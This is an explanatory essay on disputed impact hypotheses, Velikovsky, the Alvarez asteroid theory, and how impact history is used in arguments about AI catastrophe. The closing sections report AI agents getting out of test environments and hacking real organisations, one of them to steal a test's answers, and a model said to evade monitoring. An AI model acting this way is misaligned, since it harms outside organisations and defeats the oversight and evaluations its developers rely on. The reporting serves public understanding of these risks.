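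James Powell, a geologist who had written a book about the Alvarez hypothesis, argued in a 2022 article called "Premature rejection in science" that scientists were wrongly rejecting the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis, as they had once rejected continental drift, impact craters and global warming caused by people. In his account, a few early failures to reproduce the evidence had turned scientists against the hypothesis, and they took little notice when later teams succeeded.

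Powell's examples show that specialists can reject a correct idea, but not how often they do. To estimate that, he would also have to count the rejected ideas that were wrong, such as Velikovsky's. His claim about replication is more useful because others can check it. It is partly right about the spherules, which LeCompte found where Surovell had not. But critics have not relied only on those first failed replications. The blind test, the work on dating and the Greenland temperature record came years later.

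### Tall el-Hammam

Many of the same researchers also claimed that an explosion in the air had destroyed Tall el-Hammam, a city near the Dead Sea, about 3,600 years ago. Their 2021 paper in *Scientific Reports* suggested that the disaster might have inspired the story of Sodom. This suggestion recalls Velikovsky's use of biblical stories as records of real events. The claim is separate from the Younger Dryas hypothesis, but it relied on some of the same methods.

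The image analyst Elisabeth Bik noticed signs that the authors had altered photographs. In February 2022 they admitted "inappropriate" changes to several dozen figures and published the originals, according to Retraction Watch's *Sodom comet paper to be retracted two years after editor's note* (2025). The next month, Jaret and Harris disputed the mineral evidence in *No mineralogic or geochemical evidence of impact at Tall el-Hammam* (2022). Critics also suggested that ancient metalworking could have melted the pottery and soil.

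The journal retracted the paper on April 24, 2025. In their *Retraction Note* (2025), the editors cited errors in the mineral and chemical analysis. They also cited work by Boslough and a colleague showing that the comparison with the 1908 Siberian explosion relied on exaggerated temperatures and wind speeds. Eleven authors disagreed. Allen West, who had also helped write the 2007 paper, told Retraction Watch that a small group of scientists was trying to stifle discussion. He promised to republish the article with new data. Six authors had accepted the points in Boslough's critique but said they did not affect the conclusion.

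### Where specialists stand

The British writer Graham Hancock has made the hypothesis famous through books and the Netflix series *Ancient Apocalypse*. He says the comet destroyed an advanced civilization whose survivors taught farming and building to other peoples. Archaeologists have found no trace of such a civilization, and even proof of an impact would not be evidence for one. Hancock's claims are also a poor reason to dismiss the spherules or the platinum.

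No survey has measured opinion, but most geologists, archaeologists and impact specialists who have published on the impact hypothesis reject it. Most climate scientists still attribute the cold to a change in Atlantic circulation, probably after a flood of meltwater. Researchers now disagree mainly about whether volcanoes contributed. Ice cores record a large eruption about 12,870 years ago, just as the cooling began. The best-known candidate, Germany's Laacher See volcano, probably erupted too early. Warken, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) matched a trace of its sulfur in a German stalagmite to the ice cores, and Eos reports that the eruption came about 150 years before the cold. In Science Norway's *A mysterious climate shock cooled the northern part of the world*, the geologist Jostein Bakke says that meltwater weakened the ocean's transfer of heat and that eruptions may explain why the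 cold was so sudden and severe.

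## Did the Velikovsky affair delay impact research, and why did the asteroid hypothesis succeed?

Powell argued that scientists had turned against the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis too soon. A related claim is that Velikovsky slowed impact research as a whole. According to this claim, scientists after 1950 avoided studying catastrophes from space because they feared that colleagues would associate them with him, and so recognized the importance of impacts later than they otherwise would have. For this to be true, some scientists must have dropped a project, kept a result to themselves or met with disbelief because of him.

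### Testimony from impact researchers

The astronomer Milan Ćirković made a mild version of the claim that the affair delayed impact research in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), an article about why nobody has detected other civilizations. He wrote that Lyell's victory over Cuvier and other catastrophists had left a lasting stigma, which had clearly held back the earth sciences, and that Velikovsky then brought "an additional layer of suspicion." Ćirković attributed most of the harm to the older stigma, and he relied on published histories rather than the recollections of people who had felt it. Duncan Steel, an astronomer who searched for asteroids, also wrote in his 1995 book *Rogue Asteroids and Doomsday Comets* that the affair had slowed progress.

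The best testimony comes from David Morrison, who wrote to 25 leading researchers on impacts and related subjects to ask what influence, if any, Velikovsky had had on their work. He did this for "Velikovsky at Fifty," a 2001 article in *Skeptic* magazine, and The Skeptic's Dictionary's *reader comments* (2001) reprints his summary. None of the 25 saw any value in Velikovsky's theories. Morrison concluded that Velikovsky's reputation had "sometimes impeded acceptance of their own work," or had at least irritated them when they described that work to the public.

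These answers are evidence that the stigma existed, but weak evidence of how much it mattered. All 25 had done the research anyway and become prominent for it. Anyone who had given up would probably not have been on Morrison's list, so he could have missed the worst harm. On the other hand, Morrison had been arguing against Velikovsky since the 1970s, and scientists who despised Velikovsky may have been quick to blame him for their difficulties. Morrison's summary mentions nobody who abandoned a project.

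### What scientists published after 1950

Geologists did not find impact craters more slowly when Velikovsky was most famous, which suggests that fear of him did not keep scientists away from impacts. By French's counts, they added 35 craters to the known total between 1960 and 1968 and about 50 more by 1980, or roughly four a year in both periods. The second period includes the San Francisco symposium and the ten issues of *Pensée* devoted to Velikovsky. French also argues that impact geology became a real scientific discipline in 1963, the year the *American Behavioral Scientist* revived the Velikovsky dispute.

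Scientists also kept suggesting that impacts might threaten life. Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) lists several early warnings. Fletcher Watson, a Harvard astronomer, wrote in 1941 about the danger from an asteroid a few miles wide, and Baldwin discussed large impacts in 1949. After *Worlds in Collision* came out, Ernst Öpik, the geologist Harold Masursky and Urey (in *Nature* in 1973) all proposed that impacts might explain mass extinctions, as did de Laubenfels and McLaren. In the late 1960s, engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked out how to stop an asteroid headed for Earth.

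Few scientists followed up any of these ideas. Scientists had paid just as little attention to Watson and Baldwin, who wrote before almost anyone had heard of Velikovsky, so his book cannot explain all of the neglect. However, a list of publications leaves out any papers that scientists were too nervous to write.

Morrison and Chapman met resistance as late as 1988, when they offered a talk on the modern impact hazard to a conference on mass extinctions at Snowbird, Utah. The organizers rejected the talk, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the K-Pg boundary, but allowed a poster after an appeal. *Science* later declined to send the pair's paper on the hazard to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994.

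Impact researchers would probably have faced some ridicule even if Velikovsky had never published his theories. Chapman blames some of their trouble on a "giggle factor", which he connects with the tale of Chicken Little, who thought the sky was falling, and with the weapons scientists who wanted to bomb asteroids. Science fiction contributed as well. According to Time's *Did Comets Kill the Dinosaurs?*, many critics of the comet-shower theories that followed the Alvarez paper considered them half-baked imitations of H. G. Wells.

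### Other causes of delay

Glen gives four reasons why most scientists received the asteroid hypothesis coolly in 1980. It conflicted with uniformitarianism, it relied on chemical evidence that paleontologists did not normally use, the cause it proposed seemed improbable, and most of the scientists who proposed it came from outside the earth and life sciences. All four reasons would have applied without Velikovsky.

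Bretz's flood shows how much the first reason could matter, because geologists began resisting the idea in the 1920s even though it involved nothing from space. But Olsen (1986), in *Impact Theory*, points out that most geologists and biologists had never denied that rare catastrophes played some part in the history of life. The new theory went further by attributing some of the most obvious patterns in that history to impacts. Some of the resistance may have been to the size of this claim, which was reasonable to doubt.

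Scientists also had little idea how often large objects strike. The astronomer Victor Clube wrote in *Narrative Report on the Hazard to Civilization due to Fireballs and Comets* that the average interval between asteroid strikes, about 100,000 years, first became apparent in the 1970s. Öpik had estimated impact rates in 1958, but his figures were too low and appeared in an obscure Irish journal. He expected an object 8.5 kilometers wide to hit only once in 260 million years, or about twice since the start of the Cambrian. There were also few people to take an interest, since by French's account the main contributors to the study of craters on the Earth in the early 1960s were two astronomers and a very few geologists.

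The timing of progress can help separate these causes. If the main obstacle was the lack of a reliable test, opinion should have shifted soon after a test appeared. It did so twice, after geologists learned to recognize old craters by their shocked minerals in the 1960s and after they found the iridium in 1980. Astronomers' opinion of Velikovsky did not improve after either discovery.

But the lack of a test does not explain everything. Luis Alvarez learned that the idea of using iridium as a clock was 25 years old, so somebody might have examined the boundary clay several years earlier. Fear of ridicule could be one reason nobody did. A simpler one is that nobody expected to find anything there. The Berkeley team did not expect to either, so they had no reason to fear ridicule for looking.

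Comparing countries gives only limited evidence about whether the Velikovsky affair delayed impact research. In the London Review of Books, the historian Steven Shapin wrote that other countries were not nearly as besotted with Velikovsky as the United States, so American scientists should have had the most reason to fear the stigma of being associated with him. Shoemaker, Chao and Dietz still made the United States a leader in crater research, but the Apollo program also gave American geologists money and a reason to study craters, which could have outweighed any stigma.

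The delay claim is most plausible for impacts in human history. Velikovsky had set his catastrophes in that period and used myths as evidence, so a scientist who did the same would invite comparison with him. In 1982 Clube and his colleague Bill Napier argued that the Earth had repeatedly passed through the debris of a giant comet in historical times, and that people had recorded the results as myths. Ellenberger, who took this idea seriously, complained in letters on The Skeptic's Dictionary that Sagan, Chapman and Morrison saw no truth in the myths because Velikovsky's account of the planets was impossible. If he described their reasoning correctly, it was a mistake, though they had a better reason for caution, since most myths have no dates.

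To show that Velikovsky delayed research on older impacts, a historian would need documents from the time, such as a referee's report that rejected a paper on craters by comparing it to *Worlds in Collision*, or a letter from a geologist who dropped the subject for fear of the comparison. The known evidence suggests only that Velikovsky sometimes made impact research harder to explain and perhaps harder to accept. The lack of a reliable test held it back much more.

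Even some of Velikovsky's critics distinguished his claims from catastrophism in general. In a 1974 address quoted on velikovsky.info, Morrison said that the conflict with Velikovsky was not about "catastrophism per se." He took it as obvious that impacts had scarred the Moon and planets, and said that geologists increasingly recognized the importance of sudden, violent events on Earth. In his view, Velikovsky stood apart because he claimed that the planets had nearly collided so recently.

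### Did Velikovsky help?

Others credit Velikovsky with preparing the way. Chapman and Morrison (1989), in *Catastrophism Gone Wild*, acknowledged that he had written about violent events from space several decades before most scientists knew of the evidence for them. He did reach a large audience. *Worlds in Collision* sold 55,000 copies in its first six months. Shapin cites an estimate of millions by the late 1970s, far above Wasserman's half a million, and notes that the BBC and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation made respectful documentaries about Velikovsky in 1972.

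Readers of *Worlds in Collision* do not seem to have learned from it to worry about asteroids. According to Chapman, virtually nobody except the few scientists involved knew of the impact hazard until 1989, nearly forty years after the book was published. Novels such as *Rendezvous with Rama* and *Lucifer's Hammer*, unlike Velikovsky's book, described the relevant kind of disaster, the impact of an asteroid or comet.

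Velikovsky had told his readers that asteroids were nothing to fear. Mike Baillie, a tree-ring expert who thinks comets have caused disasters in historical times, pointed this out in his 1999 book *Exodus to Arthur*. He quoted Velikovsky's statement that the only objects crossing the Earth's path were a few asteroids, "mere rocks, a few kilometres in diameter." At 20 kilometers per second, a rock three kilometers wide carries about 1.7 million megatons of energy, more than three times what Chapman and Morrison later thought would cause a global disaster. Baillie concluded that Velikovsky understood nothing about comets.

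Velikovsky also did not recognize that impacts formed the Moon's craters. Morrison points out that he attributed them to lava bubbles and electric discharges. A reader who wanted to test *Worlds in Collision* would have had no reason to look for shocked quartz or iridium.

Velikovsky may have had more influence on Clube and Napier. Palmer (2012), in *Science and Catastrophism, from Velikovsky to the Present Day*, lists their theory among several that arose from Velikovsky's ideas. Ellenberger says that H. S. Bellamy, an earlier writer on cosmic disasters, had convinced them that the myths meant something. Even if Palmer is right, Velikovsky would deserve credit only for encouraging one disputed line of research. He had no influence on the work at Gubbio, which began with magnetism in limestone.

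### The two theories compared

| | Velikovsky | Alvarez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Needs an unknown force to move planets into their present orbits | Needs only a falling asteroid |
| Measurable trace | No dust layer in Greenland ice where the theory requires one | Iridium in the boundary clay |
| Riskiest prediction | Petroleum clouds on Venus, which do not exist | Iridium wherever the boundary is intact, which geologists found around the world |
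| Dates | Encounters from about 1500 to 687 BC, which eclipse records and ice cores contradict | One impact, whose date matches the crater and the extinction |
| Authors | A psychiatrist | A Nobel laureate in physics, a geologist and two nuclear chemists |
| Response to criticism | Rarely gave ground | Changed details but kept the main claims |

The table oversimplifies the contrast. Velikovsky gave dates and made some risky predictions, which many fringe theorists avoid. He deserves credit for making his theory testable, although this also made its errors easier to show.

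The theories also faced different competition. Velikovsky asked astronomers to replace an account of the planets' motions that had predicted eclipses for centuries. Accepting the Alvarez team's hypothesis did not require scientists to give up a successful theory, because paleontologists had not settled what caused the dinosaurs' extinction. Chapman cites Powell's argument that the many earlier explanations were poorly developed and not widely accepted, which left room for a new one.

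The open question alone does not explain the Alvarezes' success, because de Laubenfels, McLaren and Urey had the same opportunity. The Alvarezes succeeded mainly because anyone with the right laboratory could measure the iridium, including people who disliked them. Supporters of the volcanic explanation looked for weaknesses in the standard methods, and Glen found that their attacks prompted research of unprecedented precision. By 1994 the debate had produced more than 2,500 publications. Velikovsky, by contrast, relied mainly on ancient texts, and readers could argue indefinitely about which passages recorded real events.

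### How much did the Nobel Prize matter?

Luis Alvarez's reputation probably helped the hypothesis get a hearing, because a famous physicist could attract reporters and persuade busy colleagues to read a paper outside their field. Glen also found that the debate moved too fast for most scientists to follow, so they relied heavily on one or a few senior leaders on each side. A scientist who trusted Alvarez might have accepted his conclusion without checking the chemistry.

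Urey's case suggests that the prize alone would not have been enough. Urey, also a Nobel laureate, proposed in *Nature* seven years before the Berkeley paper that a comet had killed the dinosaurs, but hardly anyone responded. He lacked the iridium evidence that the Alvarez team had. Smit and Hertogen, who had no Nobel Prize, published similar evidence from Spain shortly before the Berkeley team.

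Alvarez's standing also failed to persuade most of the people who knew most about dinosaurs. Hardly any of the vertebrate paleontologists in Browne's survey blamed an impact for the extinction, and Alvarez's insults are unlikely to have made the others more receptive. The paleontologist David Raup did change his mind, after helping to analyze data on the extinction of marine animals, according to The Scientist's *New Ideas Are Guilty Until Proved Innocent*. He went on to argue that mass extinctions come every 26 million years.

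Palmer thinks specialists dismissed Velikovsky partly because he was not an expert in any of the subjects he wrote about. The Alvarez team were also outsiders to paleontology, but they were experts in the methods they used. Velikovsky did have some support from Einstein, who was far more famous than Luis Alvarez. Ellenberger reports that Einstein, after reading part of the manuscript in 1946, wrote to Velikovsky that he had shown that catastrophes from space had happened, but that Venus was most emphatically not the cause. Velikovsky took comfort in Einstein's agreement about the catastrophes and ignored his objection about Venus.

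### How each side answered its critics

Velikovsky's daughter, replying in *Physics Today* to a letter from Morrison, quoted her father's statement that opponents should ask "did it happen" and not "how likely was it." This was a sensible standard and a fair answer to Sagan's calculation of the odds. But Morrison had already asked whether the near-collisions happened, and had listed traces they should have left.

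Velikovsky was often evasive when critics checked his sources. At a November 1974 meeting, the physicist Michael Friedlander accused him of misquoting the astronomer Raymond Lyttleton, who had written that it was "even possible" that Venus and the other inner planets had come from the giant planets. Velikovsky had changed this to "must." Friedlander recalled that Velikovsky asked where he had written that, then changed the subject when he saw a photocopy. Ellenberger later noted in Velikovsky's defense that someone had found a 1941 paper in which Lyttleton did use "must."

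Something similar had happened at Brown University in 1965. The historian Abraham Sachs criticized Velikovsky on many points, and Velikovsky promised to answer them all the next day. According to Ellenberger, Sachs did not come back and Velikovsky offered no answers. Velikovsky later typed rebuttals to the other speakers but left only unfinished pencil notes on Sachs. Huber, who debated Velikovsky in San Francisco, told Buja and Künsch that he considered him a charlatan when it came to history because of such evasiveness and refusal to listen.

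The scientists on the other side were not always more open. Ellenberger wrote to Sagan about the errors in his critique, and Sagan replied, in effect, that he knew of none. In the dispute over the dinosaurs' extinction, Glen found that scientists in every camp regularly used outdated data or left out evidence against their views. Supporters of the impact hypothesis at first dismissed signs that species had died out in several steps. When those signs accumulated in the mid-1980s, supporters proposed several impacts spread over one to three million years. At the time, it was hard to tell whether they were willing to learn from the evidence or were protecting the hypothesis from it.

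In the Alvarez debate, however, opponents could test the evidence regardless of how either side behaved. They could collect clay from the same cliffs, send unlabeled samples to other laboratories and date the crater. Later work at El Kef found no significant early losses among the plankton, and the dates came to fit a single impact at Chicxulub, so there was no need to propose extra impacts.

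## What the history of impact research is taken to show about AI catastrophe

AI catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI systems will cause worldwide harm, up to human extinction. People might misuse the systems, or lose control of ones that pursue goals nobody intended. Some historians think impact research changed how people think about extinction, and some people who warn about AI compare it to an asteroid heading for Earth.

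### Catastrophism and the idea of human extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks beliefs about human extinction changed in a few abrupt steps. In Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023), Torres starts with the physicists of the 1850s, who realized that the Sun would eventually burn out. A century later, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test convinced many people that a nuclear war could kill everyone. Scientists still thought nature posed no such threat, because they believed natural disasters were always local. In Torres's account, the Alvarez hypothesis and the discovery of the Chicxulub crater ended that belief. Torres quotes Morrison, who wrote in 1993 that scientists could not rule out a comet impact that "might lead to human extinction." Today's fear of AI is the latest step in this account.

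Torres is right that concern about impacts came late, but the change was less abrupt than Torres suggests. Some paleontologists were still disputing the cause of the extinction in 2010, though Torres writes that the crater brought the whole scientific community into agreement almost overnight. Congress asked NASA to study the impact hazard in 1990, a year before geologists identified the crater.

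The connection with AI is the weakest part of the argument. The mathematician I. J. Good was already writing in 1965 about "ultraintelligent" machines and whether people could control them. The asteroid hypothesis may have made extinction easier to imagine, but people could worry about AI without it.

Thomas Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, dates the idea of human extinction much earlier, to the Enlightenment, and attributes it to the new sciences of the Earth, populations and probability. Before then, most thinkers assumed that everything possible would eventually happen, so a lost species would one day return. On the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Moynihan cites the astronomer Edmond Halley, who suggested around 1700 that the shock of a comet could destroy every living thing. Halley thought this had happened several times, but that life had filled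 the world again after each disaster. Lyell similarly wrote that the iguanodon might reappear in the woods. He accepted that humans could die out like other animals only in the late 1850s, while thinking about Darwin's theory of evolution.

These examples count against a simple link between catastrophism and the fear of extinction. Halley believed in global catastrophes but not in permanent extinction, while Lyell, who opposed the idea of global catastrophes, came to accept human extinction for biological reasons. Moynihan relies heavily on quotations, which show what particular writers thought but not how many people agreed. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities of all*, at first found the explanation that earlier generations had ignored extinction because of a strange belief too convenient, but the number of quotations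 eventually persuaded him.

The historian David Sepkoski thinks that fear of a man-made disaster also affected how people received the asteroid hypothesis. In Rorotoko's *Catastrophic Thinking* (2020), he describes how the public heard about the hypothesis and nuclear winter at about the same time and readily connected them. He also told Rorotoko that world wars, nuclear weapons and environmental damage had influenced scientists' acceptance of past mass extinctions. These fears may help explain why the hypothesis attracted so much attention, but the physical evidence for it, such as the iridium in the clay at Gubbio, does not depend on them.

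### AI as an approaching asteroid

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used an asteroid comparison to answer people who thought it was too early to worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He argued that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, nobody would wait until the last year to start work on stopping it. This is a good answer to that objection, since a small push like DART's takes many years to move an asteroid out of the Earth's way. But the comparison gives no reason to think that superintelligence would be dangerous, so Russell had to argue for that separately.

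The physicist Max Tegmark made a broader comparison with the film *Don't Look Up*, in which astronomers find a comet heading for the Earth and politicians and much of the public ignore them. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023), he wrote that governments would probably try to deflect a real asteroid, but that people met warnings about superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. In the TIME interview *Max Tegmark*, he called the film an excellent picture of the present, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence."

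The astronomers in the film have calculated the comet's orbit and know that it will hit Earth. Most people who reject Tegmark's warning doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe at all, so his comparison assumes the point they dispute. He may also overestimate how prepared we are for asteroids, since no country has a spacecraft ready to deflect one.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He put it at about 1 in 1,000,000 from asteroids and comets, 1 in 10 from AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and 1 in 6 from all causes combined.

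By these figures, AI is 100,000 times as dangerous as asteroids and comets. Ord warned that each estimate was rough and could easily be three times too high or too low. The asteroid figure is low partly because astronomers have tracked nearly all of the largest near-Earth asteroids. The AI figure reflects Ord's judgment of the arguments and of what experts believed in 2020. In a 2024 talk about the book, he described some later developments in AI as reassuring and others as worrying.

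### Can anyone estimate the odds of an AI catastrophe?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on estimates like Ord's. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that asteroids are an exception among threats to human survival, because scientists can estimate the risk from counts of past impacts and from physics. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Forecasters of AI risk have no such record and no reliable theory of how people will develop and govern the technology, so they have to use their judgment.

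The asteroid estimates also required judgment, since Chapman and Morrison had to assume how many people a global disaster would kill. But astronomers could reduce their uncertainty about the number of asteroids by looking for more of them.

AI forecasters have made less progress toward agreement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate at predicting events such as elections. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor report these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

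| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the tournament's participants changed their minds. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 is more than three times the experts' median and 26 times the superforecasters', though he was counting more kinds of disaster over a longer period. Tegmark writes in his essay that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, which is higher than the tournament's figures. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate was about a thousandth of hers. All these forecasts predate the AI systems of 2026, so they are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than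 of the present risk.

Forecasters' track records would not settle the disagreement, because they hardly show whether someone exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the more accurate forecaster scored better.

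Molly Hickman (2024), who then worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that putting probabilities on rare events can still help policymakers. Hickman argued that numbers make forecasters accountable, since others can see who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good argument for forecasts that can be checked within a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also see a use for. It does not help much with forecasts of extinction, because nobody could check them after an extinction.

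Others have looked for past events comparable to an AI catastrophe. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) collected benchmarks for the chance that humans go extinct or that AI takes over humanity's resources. He acknowledged that interpreting and combining them required several decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider comparisons such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, and accept that past events can suggest what might go wrong. But they think we can't learn from such events whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Estimates of the risk based on animal extinctions will also be very different from those based on the Industrial Revolution.

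*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also argues that the chance of an asteroid strike and a personal estimate that AI will kill everyone are different kinds of probability, though people write both as percentages.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say that governments should not restrict AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader objected in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides. This is fair, because if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to know that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence that the risk is low.

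### How AI differs from an asteroid

AI exists only because people build it, which makes its risk harder even to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that astronomers can first estimate the danger from asteroids as if nobody would try to stop one, then estimate how much a deflection would help. There is no similar starting point for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a useful product. People could also decide not to build a dangerous system, but companies have a reason to keep building AI because they make money from it.

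Unlike an asteroid, an AI system can also react to countermeasures, and it may behave differently if it can tell it is being watched. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes OpenAI's Astra model as excellent at avoiding monitoring. A reassuring test result for such a model is therefore weaker evidence than a radar measurement of an asteroid's orbit.

### Ridicule as evidence

Like Tegmark, impact researchers complained about mockery, and they blamed a "giggle factor" for some of their difficulties. Their being right about impacts doesn't show that warnings about AI will also turn out to be right, because other rejected ideas were wrong. Powell ignores those ideas too when he defends the Younger Dryas impact hypothesis.

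If 10 of every 100 startling ideas were right, and scientists ridiculed half of the right ones and nine-tenths of the wrong ones, they would ridicule 5 right ideas and 81 wrong ones. Only about 6 percent of the ridiculed ideas would be right. These numbers are invented, but ridicule counts slightly against an idea whenever scientists ridicule wrong ideas more often than right ones. It is poor evidence either way, and it mattered much less in the asteroid debate than measurements of iridium did.

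### Agents that left their test environments

AI researchers can now study incidents as well as arguments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own, had escaped from a test of its hacking skills. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI had loosened the agent's usual safeguards for the test. The agent found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the test's hidden answers.

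Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its test runs and found three in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. The European Commission may open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December and could fine them up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

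On a mild reading, people made mistakes in setting up the tests. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation of the first three cases. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the connection on. The models mistook real systems for part of the exercise and broke into them through simple weaknesses such as bad passwords. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said that OpenAI's agent had not gone rogue either, but had cheated on a task it was given.

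Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, took the OpenAI incident more seriously. He did not think the agent had developed malicious goals, but said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. Stephen Casper of Harvard thought that OpenAI had contained and monitored the agent poorly. OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), discusses misaligned behavior in training as well as gaps in the company's safeguards. The mild reading fits Anthropic's first three cases better than OpenAI's, because OpenAI's agent did more than mistake a real system for a simulated one when it broke into a company to steal the answers. In both companies' tests, though, the models did damage without aiming to harm people.

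Three cases in 141,000 runs is about 1 in 47,000, but this is not the rate at which Anthropic's models misbehave. The company was looking for one kind of failure, and a model with no internet connection could not have failed in that way. Astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because the same physics governs asteroids of every size. No one can extrapolate from these incidents to a catastrophe in that way, because future AI systems will have different abilities and face different safeguards.

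The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has looked at whether people could catch an AI agent that misbehaves. Its December 2026 paper *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes the properties of AI models that make this possible. It reports that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected, and mentions an incident during the institute's own testing.

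The news about safeguards is somewhat better. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government said that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, though every system tested was still vulnerable. This result concerns people who try to misuse a model, while the December report concerns models that misbehave on their own, so both trends can be real. Mills likewise writes that models may be getting safer while becoming harder to monitor. If they are getting safer, weaker monitoring may do little harm for now. But models may only seem safer because people are catching less of what they do, which would be more worrying.
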